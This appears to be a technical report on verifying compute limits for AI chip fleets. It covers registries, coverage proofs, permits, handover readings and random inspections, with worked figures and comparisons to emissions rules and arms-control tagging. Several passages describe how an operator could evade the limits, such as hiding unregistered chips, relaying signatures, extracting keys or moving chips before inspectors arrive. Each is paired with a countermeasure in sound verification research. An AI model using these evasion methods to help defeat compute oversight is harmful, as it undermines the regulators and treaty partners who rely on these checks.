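Counting a permanently failed chip at its maximum compute every month would be unfair, and the overcount would grow as more chips failed. To prevent this, an independent witness, such as an inspector or the manufacturer that takes the chip back, can confirm that the chip no longer computes, and the registry's keeper then records it as retired.

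The record only shows the chip's condition on the day of the check. If its last reading was on day 10 and the witness saw it destroyed on day 15, the operator should still count the maximum computation the chip could have done in the five days between, 4.32 × 10^20 operations. For 500 chips this comes to 2.16 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of the limit. If the manufacturer can recover the final count from the chip's memory, the operator doesn't need this estimate.

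A working chip can also permanently lose the ability to report. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an attempt to open the enclosure makes the hardware erase the private key that signs the chip's claims. Disabling the AI chip as well is optional, and without that option an operator might trigger the erasure on purpose to keep a chip that still computes but can never sign a reading. Counting the chip at its maximum possible compute until a witness confirms its destruction removes the incentive to do this.

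### The emissions precedent

Part 75 of the US environmental regulations sets out what emissions figure the owner of a power plant must enter when its chimney monitor stops working. Owners covered by the rule need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide their plants emit, so, like a chip operator, they want the total to look small. The section *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) bases the sulphur dioxide figure on how long the gap lasts and how reliably the monitor has worked.

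| Hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 80% to under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
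| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could emit | Same |

An owner with a reliable monitor therefore faces no penalty for a short gap, and only an owner whose monitor often fails has to enter the physical maximum. For some gases the cautious value is a low one, so the owner must enter a low percentile for oxygen where a low reading would raise the calculated heat input.

eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, which covers the wider set of rules, allows an owner to avoid substitute figures by using a certified backup monitor. It also requires the maximum potential concentration for a newly certified monitor with no earlier data. A power meter on each server could perhaps serve as a backup for chips, since a chip that drew no power did no work.

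The scale for chimneys does not transfer directly to chips. A chimney monitor measures a concentration, so a missed hour is lost for good, but a chip's counter keeps adding, so the next reading includes everything that happened during a gap. Only a missing reading at the end of the month needs a substitute, so a chip regulator has less need to be lenient about short gaps.

Percentiles are also riskier for chips, because an operator can choose which of its 100,000 chips to silence. Suppose the rule assigned each silent chip the 90th percentile of the other chips' usage, and the operator spread the remaining work evenly over those other chips. The fraud would still work, but the operator would have to silence 6,282 chips running at full speed, instead of 3,859, to bring 1.1 × 10^26 under the limit.

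### Chips that stop unless they report

Chips could also be built to stop working if they have not reported recently. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block a chip that fails to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and that regulators could change the interval. Three months is too long for a 30-day compute limit, because a chip that stopped reporting could run at full speed for the whole 30 days.

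O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence in which the issuer signs a permit for a set number of operations. When the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows until it receives another permit. Each permit names one chip, so the operator cannot use it on another. Each also carries a higher number than the last, so the chip rejects an old permit if the operator tries to reuse it. Customers already pay to unlock functions on some Intel chips through a licensing system called Intel On Demand.

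For a fleet limit, the issuer would grant a chip a new permit only in exchange for a fresh reading. If each permit allowed seven days at full speed, a chip that stopped reporting could perform at most 6.048 × 10^20 further operations. The proof could add that amount to the total for each such chip, so 500 of them would add 3.0 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the limit. Even if the regulator mistakenly counted these further operations as zero, the operator would have to stop 16,535 chips from reporting to hide 10^25 operations.

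A fault in the permit system could stop an honest operator's working chips, whereas a missed reading only raises the reported total. Weekly permits for 100,000 chips would mean about 14,000 renewals a day, and smaller permits would give tighter control but need renewing more often. O'Gara and colleagues list verification across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

Whoever issues the permits can also switch off the fleet, and a state may not accept a rival having that power. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility that several parties could issue permits jointly. If the issuer controls the total closely enough, permits could replace the monthly proof, because the fleet could not perform more operations than the issuer allowed. However, the issuer would then see how much work each chip was permitted to do, which is part of what the proof is meant to hide. Permits also depend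 on the same missing hardware as the readings. Ansari notes that developers could add maximum values to the H100's existing counters, but these are the weakest of his metering options.

### Sales, repairs and rentals

When a chip changes hands during a month, both operators need to use the same handover reading. Suppose Operator A sells a chip to Operator B at the end of day 12. The chip ran at full speed for A and runs at half speed for B.

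| Reading | Time | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Start of the month | 5.0000 × 10^21 |
| Handover | End of day 12 | 6.0368 × 10^21 |
| Closing | End of day 30 | 6.8144 × 10^21 |

Operator A reports 1.0368 × 10^21 operations and Operator B reports 7.776 × 10^20. Their total, 1.8144 × 10^21, equals the closing reading minus the opening reading, so they left no operations out and counted none twice.

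If each operator chose its own reading, A could stop counting at the end of day 10 and B could start at the end of day 14. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would count the 2.592 × 10^20 operations in between. If A instead stopped at the end of day 14 and B started at the end of day 10, both would count those operations.

The registry's keeper should therefore record a commitment to a single handover reading, which both proofs must use. If A and B are unrelated, each has a reason to check the reading, because A wants an early one and B wants a late one. Two companies with the same owner could agree on an old reading and shift A's work to B, if B has room under its limit. To prevent this, the keeper can send the chip a random number to include in the handover reading, and date the transfer to when it receives that reading. B learns the chip's lifetime usage, but the regulator does not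 have to see it.

If an operator sells a broken chip that cannot produce a handover reading, that operator should remain responsible for it at the maximum charge until someone obtains a reading or a witness confirms that the chip was destroyed. Otherwise, operators could sell each other chips that do not report, and nobody would be responsible for the gap.

A new chip can start from the reading its manufacturer took after testing it. A replacement for a failed chip has its own key and needs its own entry, and the old chip still needs a final reading or a retirement record. The same applies if a repair replaces the circuit that holds the counter, since the new counter would start from zero. Spare chips should be registered before use. Salpekar and colleagues keep some GPUs on standby to replace failed ones, and an unregistered spare could take over a failed chip's work without adding to the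 total.

Rented chips are simplest to count if the company that runs the data centre remains responsible for them. Customers can then change without a handover reading, and the total still includes their work. If customers were responsible instead, a chip rented by the hour could need 720 handover readings a month.

The simpler rule does not limit what one customer can do across several data centres. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among others. He cites a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. Providers would have to share customer records to do this, because each fleet's proof covers only its own chips.

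## What must the regulator know that the operator did not supply?

The rules for awkward cases, such as counting compute for silent chips and using a shared reading at handover, apply only to chips in the registry. How much a coverage proof shows therefore depends on who decided which chips to register. If the operator decided, and the regulator has no other source of information, no proof can show that the fleet stayed under its limit.

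### Two fleets that look the same

Take an honest operator that owns 96,141 chips, all registered. Together they performed 9.9997 × 10^25 operations in the month, so the operator complied with the limit of 10^26. Now take a cheating operator with the same 96,141 registered chips and the same readings, plus 3,859 chips in an undeclared building, which ran at full speed all month. Its true total is 1.1 × 10^26. The argument that the regulator cannot tell these two apart has four premises:

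1. The regulator learns about the fleet only from what the operator sends. It may add random challenges, but it picks them in the same way for both operators.
2. The cheating operator can send exactly what the honest one would send, because it has the same registered chips and the same keys. The hidden chips don't have to sign anything.
3. The regulator bases its decision on what it has received.
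4. The regulator accepts the honest operator's claim.

The regulator therefore also accepts the cheating operator's claim. The same reasoning applies if the regulator uses chance or suspicion in its decision. It is as likely to reject the honest operator as the cheating one, so a test that exposed the hidden building half the time would also fail half of all honest fleets with the same readings.

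An operator that hides unregistered chips can still produce a valid proof, because its registered chips did stay under the limit. The regulator is wrong to infer that the registered chips are the whole fleet.

A regulator that gave up the third or fourth premise would decide arbitrarily or fail honest operators. That leaves two options. It can find a source other than the operator, or it can make chips hard to use unless they take part in reporting. Tax authorities do the first when they collect wage figures from employers as well as from taxpayers.

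### Better proofs, more proofs and locked chips

The regulator cannot tell the two fleets apart by using stronger cryptography. An operator can sign with every key it discloses without proving that it holds no others. Even if operators handed over every registered chip's complete log in plain text, the cheating operator would hand over 96,141 genuine logs and not mention the building. Secrecy therefore doesn't cause the gap, and a zero-knowledge proof doesn't widen it.

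More frequent proofs don't help either. Hourly proofs would repeat the comparison 720 times in the month, and the hidden chips would be missing each time. Frequency does help with exchanges that borrow assets shortly before a monthly proof, and *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* recommends it for that reason. The regulator could also hold a surprise roll-call, in which every registered chip has to sign a fresh random number within seconds, but that would only show that the operator has at least 96,141 chips. The regulator needs to know that it has at most that many.

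Chips that will not run unless registered are a better reply, because the 3,859 hidden chips would then be useless. Baker and colleagues call such chips "compliance-locked" and list them as one way to deal with undeclared clusters. They add that the locks give assurance only after the regulator has done the less technical work of tracking down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. The regulator has to know that every chip the operator could have obtained has a working lock, which it cannot learn from the operator. Chips sold before the locks existed are a particular problem. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre GPUs in 2023.

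Locks make it easier to establish the fact that must come from outside the operator. The regulator only has to find out who makes chips without locks and where the old ones are, instead of counting each operator's chips. Advanced chips come from a few large factories, so their makers are easier to track than the many operators.

Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version for states that would not give a rival the power to switch off their chips. A small, known set of the operator's own chips would approve licences for all the others, and the regulator would monitor every message to and from that set. The operator would keep control of the licences, but a chip in a hidden building would still have to request one, and the regulator would see the request.

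### What each piece of outside knowledge buys

The value of an outside fact depends on which frauds the operator could still commit once the regulator knows it. The table uses a hypothetical operator that owns 100,000 chips and wants to hide 3,859 busy ones.

| What the regulator knows from elsewhere | Fraud that it stops | Fraud that still works |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's verification key | Registering chips that exist only as keys on a laptop | Registering 96,141 genuine chips and leaving out the rest |
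| The number of chips in the fleet (100,000) | Submitting a list of 96,141 entries | Filling the other 3,859 places with invented keys that sign idle readings |
| Both the key and the number | Invented chips and short lists | Filling the 3,859 places with genuine chips that stand idle |
| A list of the fleet's chips, or its root, compiled from records the operator does not control | Replacing a busy listed chip with an idle one | Running chips that never entered those records |
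| The previous root and a log of changes | Dropping 3,859 chips from July's list after registering them in June | Running chips that were missing from the first list |

The manufacturer's verification key is the easiest of these to obtain. At the factory, the manufacturer signs a certificate for each chip's public key, and anyone with the verification key can check the certificates. The verification key is one short public number that works for millions of chips. But a certificate shows only that a chip is genuine, not who owns it or how many other chips the owner has.

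The regulator must get the number of chips from a source such as sales records. Similarly, *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* treats an exchange's number of customers as public because the law requires exchanges to report it. The number alone is not enough, because the operator can generate 3,859 keys on a laptop in a few seconds and use them to sign whatever readings it likes.

The regulator has to know which chips belong to the fleet. If it knows only the key and the number of chips, the operator must present 100,000 certified keys but can leave its busiest chips off the list and substitute other genuine ones. The operator can borrow the substitutes instead of buying them, because each has to sign only an opening and a closing reading and can stay switched off in between. If the regulator also knows how many chips of each type the fleet has, the operator can't substitute obsolete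 chips, but it can still replace a chip with another of the same type.

The previous root may have come from the operator, but it still counts as outside knowledge if the regulator kept a copy and an append-only log links it to the new root, because the operator can then no longer change it. This catches an operator that registered all its chips and later tries to remove some.

### Customers as witnesses

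Cryptocurrency exchanges seem to escape the two-fleet argument. Nobody keeps an independent list of an exchange's customers, yet an exchange that leaves some out of its reported debts risks being caught, because each customer knows their own balance without relying on the exchange. The customers therefore know the whole list between them.

Designers of these proofs have argued that few customers need to check. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* cites a figure of 0.05%. If an exchange left out 10,000 customers and each had that chance of checking, the probability that at least one would notice would be 99.3%. This assumes that customers check randomly and independently. But an exchange may be able to predict who will check and cheat only the others. It can also make a deal with some customers, who then won't check.

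The paper calls such a deal an off-the-books attack. Shortly before a proof is due, an insolvent exchange asks a customer, Alice, to let it record her balance as zero. In return, it offers to pay her before other customers or give her extra interest. Its recorded debts fall to a level it can cover, the proof passes, and another customer, Bob, concludes his money is safe. Alice risks nothing by agreeing. If she begins to doubt the exchange will pay, she can check her entry, find the zero and complain like any cheated customer. If someone asks why she didn't check before, she can say she forgot. The paper concludes that a rational customer would always accept.

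Earlier designs overlooked this attack because they were meant to stop an exchange from understating its debts to honest customers, and explicitly excluded debts to dishonest ones. But the exchange owes dishonest customers money too, and Bob's chance of getting paid depends on everything it owes.

The exchange has to find customers willing to collude and offer them something, and any of them may refuse or tell someone. A fleet operator owns all 100,000 chips and needs nobody's consent, so the probability of a complaint is zero however many chips it leaves out.

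Employees who know what is in the buildings could tell a regulator about chips the operator did not declare. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could hold regular private meetings with staff, show them the relevant parts of their employer's declarations, and ask whether these match what they have seen. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so many people might notice a discrepancy. However, an operator could staff a hidden building with a small group of carefully chosen people, and the paper rates the reliability of such interview programmes as unclear.

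### Accepting only signed values

The remedy in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* is its permissioned design, in which customers sign every change to their balance. At the end of each period, the exchange publishes one commitment to the list of customers' public keys and another to the list of their balances. It also publishes a proof that it has only added to the key list and that the right customer signed every balance change. Each signature covers the period number, so the exchange cannot reuse an old signature. Auditors can check all this without seeing any balances.

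If Alice wants to help the exchange now, she has to sign a withdrawal. The published commitment then correctly records her balance as zero, and she can no longer complain that the exchange cheated her. She may still accept the deal, but she would be trusting an insolvent company to pay a debt she has signed away.

For chips, the equivalent rule is that only readings signed by registered keys may enter the total, which stops the operator from making up or altering usage figures. The coverage proof already provides this protection because it checks the signature on every reading.

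The rule offers less protection against missing readings. In the paper, an entry stays the same until its owner signs a change. This makes sense for money, because an exchange still owes a balance that nobody has touched. For a chip, the same default would carry the old counter reading forward and count the month's work as zero, so a fleet would instead need to count any chip without a new reading as having done the maximum possible work that month.

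The rule also cannot make the exchange act on a request. According to the paper, an exchange could refuse to record a deposit, so a customer who asks for a change has to check once that it went through, and a new customer has to check that the exchange added their key. Both checks depend on a person who loses money if the exchange has not acted. There is no such person when an operator hides a building and never asks to register the extra chips in it.

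Chip designers could replace the customer's check with one built into the hardware. A chip could stop working unless it received a proof that its latest reading was in the published commitment. As with other locked chips, this would depend on the regulator knowing that no unlocked chips were available.

Chip signatures also lack the deterrent that withdrawal signatures provide. Alice has a reason to refuse to sign a withdrawal because signing gives up her claim on the exchange, whereas a chip has no interests that conflict with its operator's.

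### Hidden work and hidden chips

Baker and colleagues, who consider agreements between states, say a verifier has to rule out both undeclared uses of declared clusters and undeclared clusters. If an operator registers 20,000 chips for answering users' questions and secretly trains a model on them at night, that is an undeclared use. The building with 3,859 unregistered chips is an undeclared cluster. An undeclared cluster may also be inside a known data centre, so an inspector can't assume that every chip at a registered address is registered.

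When the limit is on total operations, a coverage proof accounts for undeclared uses of registered chips, such as training at night, because the chips' counters include those operations, but it does not cover undeclared clusters.

Compute accounting, another way of checking how a fleet was used, has the same limitation. It compares the work a fleet did with the jobs its operator declared, and treats any surplus as undeclared work. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the chips sign a certificate for each job, recording how much computing time it took. Since the operator might delete some certificates, the regulator checks that the rest add up to the whole fleet's time. Baker and colleagues assume that the regulator can verify total use separately, for instance because it already knows the number of chips and the operator says they ran almost continuously.

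If the example fleet ran continuously, its 100,000 chips would run for 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. A regulator who believed the fleet had 96,141 chips would expect 69.2 million. The operator could produce certificates for that amount, and the regulator would not notice the missing 2.8 million chip-hours.

The paper also explains why a weak registry undermines a strong proof. An operator that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance on the weakest route. Suppose a coverage proof detects an omitted registered chip almost every time, while inspectors and intelligence agencies have a one in three chance of finding a hidden building. The overall chance is then about one in three, and a better proof would not raise it. Small violations on several routes can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues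 suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold on each route at half the overall figure.

### Who could keep the list

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of chip ownership less sensitive than declarations of chip use, which would cover model weights and algorithms, so operators have less reason to hide which chips they own. A hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They describe a chip registry as helpful but not strictly necessary, since an operator could declare whole clusters instead. A coverage proof does need a registry, because it matches readings to individual chips.

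The manufacturer has the best record on the day of sale. It can store each chip's public key during testing, and it knows the first buyer. Its record becomes less accurate after that, because distributors resell chips and server builders install them in machines for customers the manufacturer doesn't know. A manufacturer could also falsify the list by leaving out a production batch, or by certifying chips that don't exist, which an operator could then present as idle in place of real ones. If it kept copies of the private keys, it could sign false readings for any chip it had sold.

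Within one country, a regulator could deter most of this with audits and penalties, but it can't rely on them between rival states because the manufacturer may be acting on its government's instructions. Baker and colleagues plan for a coordinated government effort in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the verifier. They list secure key generation among the problems that an untrusted manufacturer creates.

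Customs services get their information from importers, so their records can expose gaps in a manufacturer's list. A customs declaration normally gives a category of goods, a quantity and a value, so it could help establish the number of chips, but it would not include their keys unless the law required importers to supply them. Even the number is hard to work out, because many chips arrive inside finished servers and some leave the country again. The records miss smuggled chips and chips made and used in the same country. Under a treaty, the customs service also belongs to the government whose compliance is in question.

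Some operators keep their chips in another company's data centre. This host knows which racks are running and how much electricity they use, and the operator does not control its records. The host would not normally know the chips' keys, so its records are more useful for testing a list than for compiling one. It also earns rent from the operator it would have to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that agreements could require reporting by cloud providers, who should notice a violation on their own machines before an international verifier does. A provider that failed to report a violation might then come under suspicion. But a cloud company that owns the chips and rents them out is the operator under the rule for rented chips, so its list is not independent. Operators that own their buildings have no host to supply these records.

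A treaty body has no customers to protect, and it could combine the records of manufacturers, customs services and hosts. But it would start with no records and depend on what member states gave it. Baker and colleagues think inspected states might trust a third party more than a rival not to steal information or sabotage equipment, but they expect a third party to take longer to set up and possibly be less effective. A treaty body would also lack the intelligence services of the major powers. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national agencies. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

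If a treaty body kept the registry, members would still have to compare their copies of the registry's root, since the body could show different members different lists. They could also check the list by inspecting a random sample of chips in the buildings and by comparing it with the records of other companies in the supply chain.

### Allowing for errors in the list

None of these keepers would produce an exact list. The regulator can allow for missing chips as it does for silent ones, by assuming that they ran at full speed. If it is confident that at most 1,000 of the operator's chips are missing, it can add 1,000 × 2.592 × 10^21 = 2.592 × 10^24 operations to the total, which is the same as lowering the limit by 2.6%. The cheating operator's proven total of 9.9997 × 10^25 would then fail. To get under the lower limit, the operator would have to hide 4,859 chips, far more than the 1,000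 the regulator allowed for. The regulator must get the figure of 1,000 from a source that the operator does not control.

The regulator needs more accurate information to catch smaller violations. An operator that exceeded the limit by 1% would have to hide only 386 chips running at full speed. That is 0.4% of the example fleet, and ordinary errors in sales records could easily conceal it. Baker and colleagues restrict their methods to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. If the regulator added the compute of 386 missing chips to each operator's proven total, it would catch that operator, but it would also fail any honest operator whose proven total was within 1% of the limit.

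## How do random inspections expose a chip missing from the list?

Sales and customs records can give a regulator a rough idea of how many chips an operator has. An inspector inside the data centre can go further and compare the registry with the chips themselves, in four steps:

1. The inspector picks a chip in the building at random.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it. This shows which public key, and therefore which identifier, belongs to the chip.
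3. The inspector asks for a membership proof that links this identifier to the registry root, which the registry's keeper published before the visit.
4. The inspector's own device checks the proof against the root. If nobody can supply a valid proof, the chip is unregistered and the operator has broken the rules.

The inspector needs only the root and the number of entries, so a hand-held device without a network connection can do the check. The coverage proof shows that the sum includes every registered chip, and the inspection tests whether the chips in the building are registered.

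### Starting from the chip or from the list

An inspector can also pick an entry from the registry and ask the operator to produce the chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses this method in its proposal for monitoring large training runs. The inspector confirms that the serial number on the chip matches the one requested, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the chip's logs and looks for signs of tampering.

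An inspector who asks only for chips on the list can't expose an unregistered one. If an operator registers 96,141 chips and runs another 3,859 in the same halls, it can produce every chip the inspector requests, even if the inspector requests all 96,141.

For each of five frauds, the table shows how many random picks are needed in each direction for a 99% chance of finding at least one offending chip or entry.

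| What the operator has done | Picking entries and asking for the chip | Picking chips and asking for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 96,141 chips and left out 3,859 busy ones | Never finds it | 118 |
| Left out 3,859 busy chips and registered invented keys in their place | 118 | 118 |
| Left out 3,859 busy chips and registered borrowed idle chips, which it keeps on site | Never finds it | 122 |
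| Moved 3,859 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret site | 118 | Never finds it |
| Tampered with the counters of 3,859 registered chips | 118, if the inspector examines each chip | 118, if the inspector examines each chip |

Borrowed idle chips would fool an inspector who only compared the number of chips with the registry, if the operator could hide the busy ones during the count. They also fool an inspector who works from the list, since every listed chip is genuine and present. Picking chips from the floor and looking them up in the registry still works because the busy chips have no entries. It takes 122 picks instead of 118 because the 3,859 extra chips bring the number in the building to 103,859.

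### How many chips to pick

Let f be the share of chips in the building that are unregistered, and let m be the number of random picks. Each pick lands on a registered chip with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, all m land on registered chips with probability (1 − f)^m. The probability of finding at least one unregistered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 3,859 of 100,000 chips are unregistered, the unregistered fraction f is 0.03859. The operator has a 67% chance of escaping detection after 10 picks, 14% after 50 and just under 1% after 118. To find the number of picks for a target detection probability p, the inspector divides the logarithm of 1 − p by the logarithm of 1 − f and rounds up. For 99%, this is 4.605/0.03935 = 117.02, which rounds up to 118 picks.

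| Unregistered chips among 100,000 | Fraud they make possible | Picks for 90% | Picks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,091 | Hiding 10^25 operations when all chips are equally busy | 25 | 49 |
| 3,859 | Hiding 10^25 operations on chips at full speed | 59 | 118 |
| 386 | Hiding 10^24 operations (1% of the limit) | 596 | 1,191 |
| 39 | Hiding 10^23 operations (0.1% of the limit) | 5,903 | 11,806 |

The number of picks needed is inversely proportional to the number of unregistered chips, so the operator benefits from concentrating the hidden work on fewer chips, as it did when it was dropping readings. The formula slightly overstates the number of picks because it allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice. An inspector who avoids repeats needs 117 picks instead of 118, and about 11,100 instead of 11,806 in the last row.

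Fleet size affects the number of picks needed only by changing f, the fraction of chips that are unregistered. If 3.859% of a million chips were unregistered, 118 picks would still be enough. If only 3,859 of the million were unregistered, the inspector would need 1,192 picks. An operator with several large sites therefore gains by spreading its unregistered chips thinly among them, as do colluding operators.

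Inspectors can spread the picks over time. With 20 picks a month, the chance of finding at least one of the 3,859 chips is about 54% in the first month and 99% after six months, provided the operator keeps running those chips.

### Shavit's estimate for AI chips

Shavit applied this kind of sampling to AI chips in 2023. In his scheme, each chip's firmware pauses at random moments, once every ten days on average, and saves a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory. The owner must later explain each hash with a record of the training run that produced it. An inspector can therefore expose a forbidden run by examining just one chip that saved a hash during it.

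His formula gives the number of chips, s, to inspect in each period:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−λT)))

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the number of operations in the training run, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, T is the number of days in the period, C is the number of chips the owner has, and λ is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day. The fraction H/aTC is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The last bracket is the probability that a chip has saved at least one snapshot, which is 95% for 30 days at 0.1 snapshots a day. The product of the fraction and the bracket is the share of chips that would incriminate the owner, so it corresponds to f.

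This version of the formula assumes that the run lasts one inspection period. If inspectors come more often, they need to check proportionally fewer chips per visit. The formula also assumes that the run uses every chip at full speed, which is cautious because a less efficient run would need more chips and be easier to catch.

Shavit's table uses a 90% probability of detection and a 30-day period. He gives Nvidia's H100 a speed of 10^15 operations per second, the same as the chips in the example fleet. GPT-3 and PaLM are real language models, and the other models in the table are projections based on DeepMind's Chinchilla language model.

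| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | Not possible in the time | 58 |

Training Chinchilla-280B takes almost exactly 10^25 operations, the amount the example operator wants to hide. For a run of 10^25 operations, Shavit's formula gives 62 inspections a month, while the simpler calculation gives 59 picks at the same 90% probability. The extra three allow for chips that happened not to save a snapshot. His table overstates the number of inspections needed when a run uses a large share of the owner's chips. For Chinchilla-1T and 100,000 chips, the table lists 60 inspections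 a year, but the formula gives about 45. The higher figure errs on the safe side and matches an approximation that is accurate only for small shares.

The estimate also depends on the length of the run. Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. But an unregistered chip is a violation whatever work it did, so an inspector who picks chips from the floor doesn't need snapshots or a record of training.

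Shavit also checked whether an owner could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is then less likely to hit one of those chips, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspection. He found that the two effects nearly cancel, so the owner reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%. The same applies to unregistered chips. If an operator hid 386 chips for ten months instead of 3,859 for one, inspectors would make 1,180 picks instead of 118, and the probability of detection would still be 99%.

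He estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The world probably has more than 10 million such chips by now, and the number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion to the number of chips.

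These figures assume a complete list of chips and their owners, because Shavit's scheme cannot select an unregistered chip for inspection. He plans to compile the list by monitoring chip production, and mentions inspecting data centres only as a second layer of assurance.

### How the assumptions can fail

The detection formula assumes that the inspector picks at random, can reach every chip, and finds the chips where the operator normally runs them. An operator that wants to cheat will try to break one of these assumptions.

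To pick at random, the inspector needs a complete set of positions to choose from. The example fleet might fill 12,500 servers with eight chips each, so the inspector could number the servers and draw from those numbers. An operator who supplies the floor plan can leave out a room, so the inspector has to walk through the building and count the servers. Rival states may not trust each other's random numbers. Each can commit to a secret number, then they can reveal the numbers together and add them, so that neither can steer the result.

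Checking every chip in a few servers is quicker than checking one chip in each of many servers, but it is far less likely to find an unregistered chip, because unregistered chips would probably fill whole servers (483 in this case). An inspector who drew 15 servers at random and checked all 120 chips in them would have only a 45% chance of finding an unregistered chip, compared with 99% for 120 chips picked separately at random. The inspector therefore has to visit about as many servers as the number of picks given by the formula.

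Lack of access is a more serious problem than a small sample. If the operator closes one hall for security reasons and puts all 3,859 unregistered chips there, sampling the other halls will never find one. Shavit regards a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as it would be in a financial audit. He also suggests that an owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building could remove the storage from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. That works when the inspector has asked for a particular serial number. If the inspector has instead picked a position in a hall, the operator could send a registered chip from a different position, so someone has to be at the server when the chip signs.

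An operator could also evade an inspection by moving chips before the inspectors arrive. If removing a server took ten minutes, 20 people could remove all 483 servers in about four hours, so the operator should get less notice than that. If inspectors finish one hall on Monday and start the next on Tuesday, the operator could move chips overnight into the hall they have already checked. To prevent this, inspectors can draw all the positions at once and watch the exits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists continuous monitoring of a site's perimeter and gates among the methods of nuclear verification.

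The operator could also register a chip after the inspector has picked it, so the proof has to lead to a root from before the visit. A chip that arrived since then needs a dated receipt from the registry's log.

Finally, the operator could make an unregistered chip look registered. It could relay the inspector's random number over the network to a registered chip elsewhere and return that chip's signature. Disconnecting the server before the test prevents this, but not if the operator has extracted registered chips' private keys and uses them to answer for the unregistered ones. Two chips would then share each stolen key. Finding both would expose the copying, but 118 picks would include both chips of such a pair only about 0.5% of the time, so inspectors would have to look for physical damage. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave marks that are nearly impossible to hide from a later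 inspection.

### Honest mistakes

Even an honest operator may have a few unregistered chips, for instance because a repair shop fitted a replacement before anyone recorded it. If one chip in 1,000 were unregistered by mistake, 118 random picks would find at least one 11% of the time, so a regulator that punished every such finding would soon punish honest operators.

Penalties could instead apply only when the sample contains two or more unregistered chips. An honest operator with this error rate would then face a penalty 0.6% of the time, but the probability of catching the operator with 3,859 unregistered chips would fall from 99% to 94%. A better response to a single unregistered chip is to sample more chips, because a clerical error is unlikely to recur. The inspector also has to find out who operates the chip, since in a shared building it may belong to another company and should then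 be listed in that company's registry.

### Tags and numerical limits

A limit on numbers is hard to check because inspecting one item does not show whether the total is over the limit. Suppose a treaty allows a state 1,000 missiles and the state keeps 1,050. An inspector who sees 200 of them cannot tell whether the state has more than 1,000. To prove the violation, inspectors would have to count the missiles at every site at the same time.

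Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin showed how tags solve this problem in arms control. If each permitted missile carries a tag that nobody can copy or transfer, the limit on numbers becomes a ban on untagged missiles. If the parties issue 1,000 tags and there are 1,050 missiles, at least 50 missiles have no tag. Finding a single untagged missile proves the violation, and inspecting 95 missiles at random would find at least one with 99% probability.

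A chip's private key can serve as its tag, so the number of registry entries equals the number of tags issued. A label on the casing would be a poor substitute because the operator could move it from a registered chip to another.

Tagging could also enforce a rough compute limit without usage counters. A regulator could cap the registry at 38,580 entries, the largest number of example chips that can't exceed the limit even at full speed, and send inspectors to look for unregistered chips. The operator wouldn't need readings or a zero-knowledge proof, but it would have to give up more than 60% of its chips to cut its work by less than 10%. With counters, it could keep a larger fleet that runs part of the time.

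Baker reports that under some nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) checked each other's weapon declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, and that the on-site methods included unique identifiers. The strongest of these systems had no known major failures, although they faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Baker also roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections states already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

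### Inspecting against a secret list

None of these checks requires the inspector to see the whole registry. The keeper gives the regulator or a treaty partner the root, which reveals no entries, and later opens only the entries for the chips that inspectors pick. One round of 118 picks reveals about 0.1% of the example registry.

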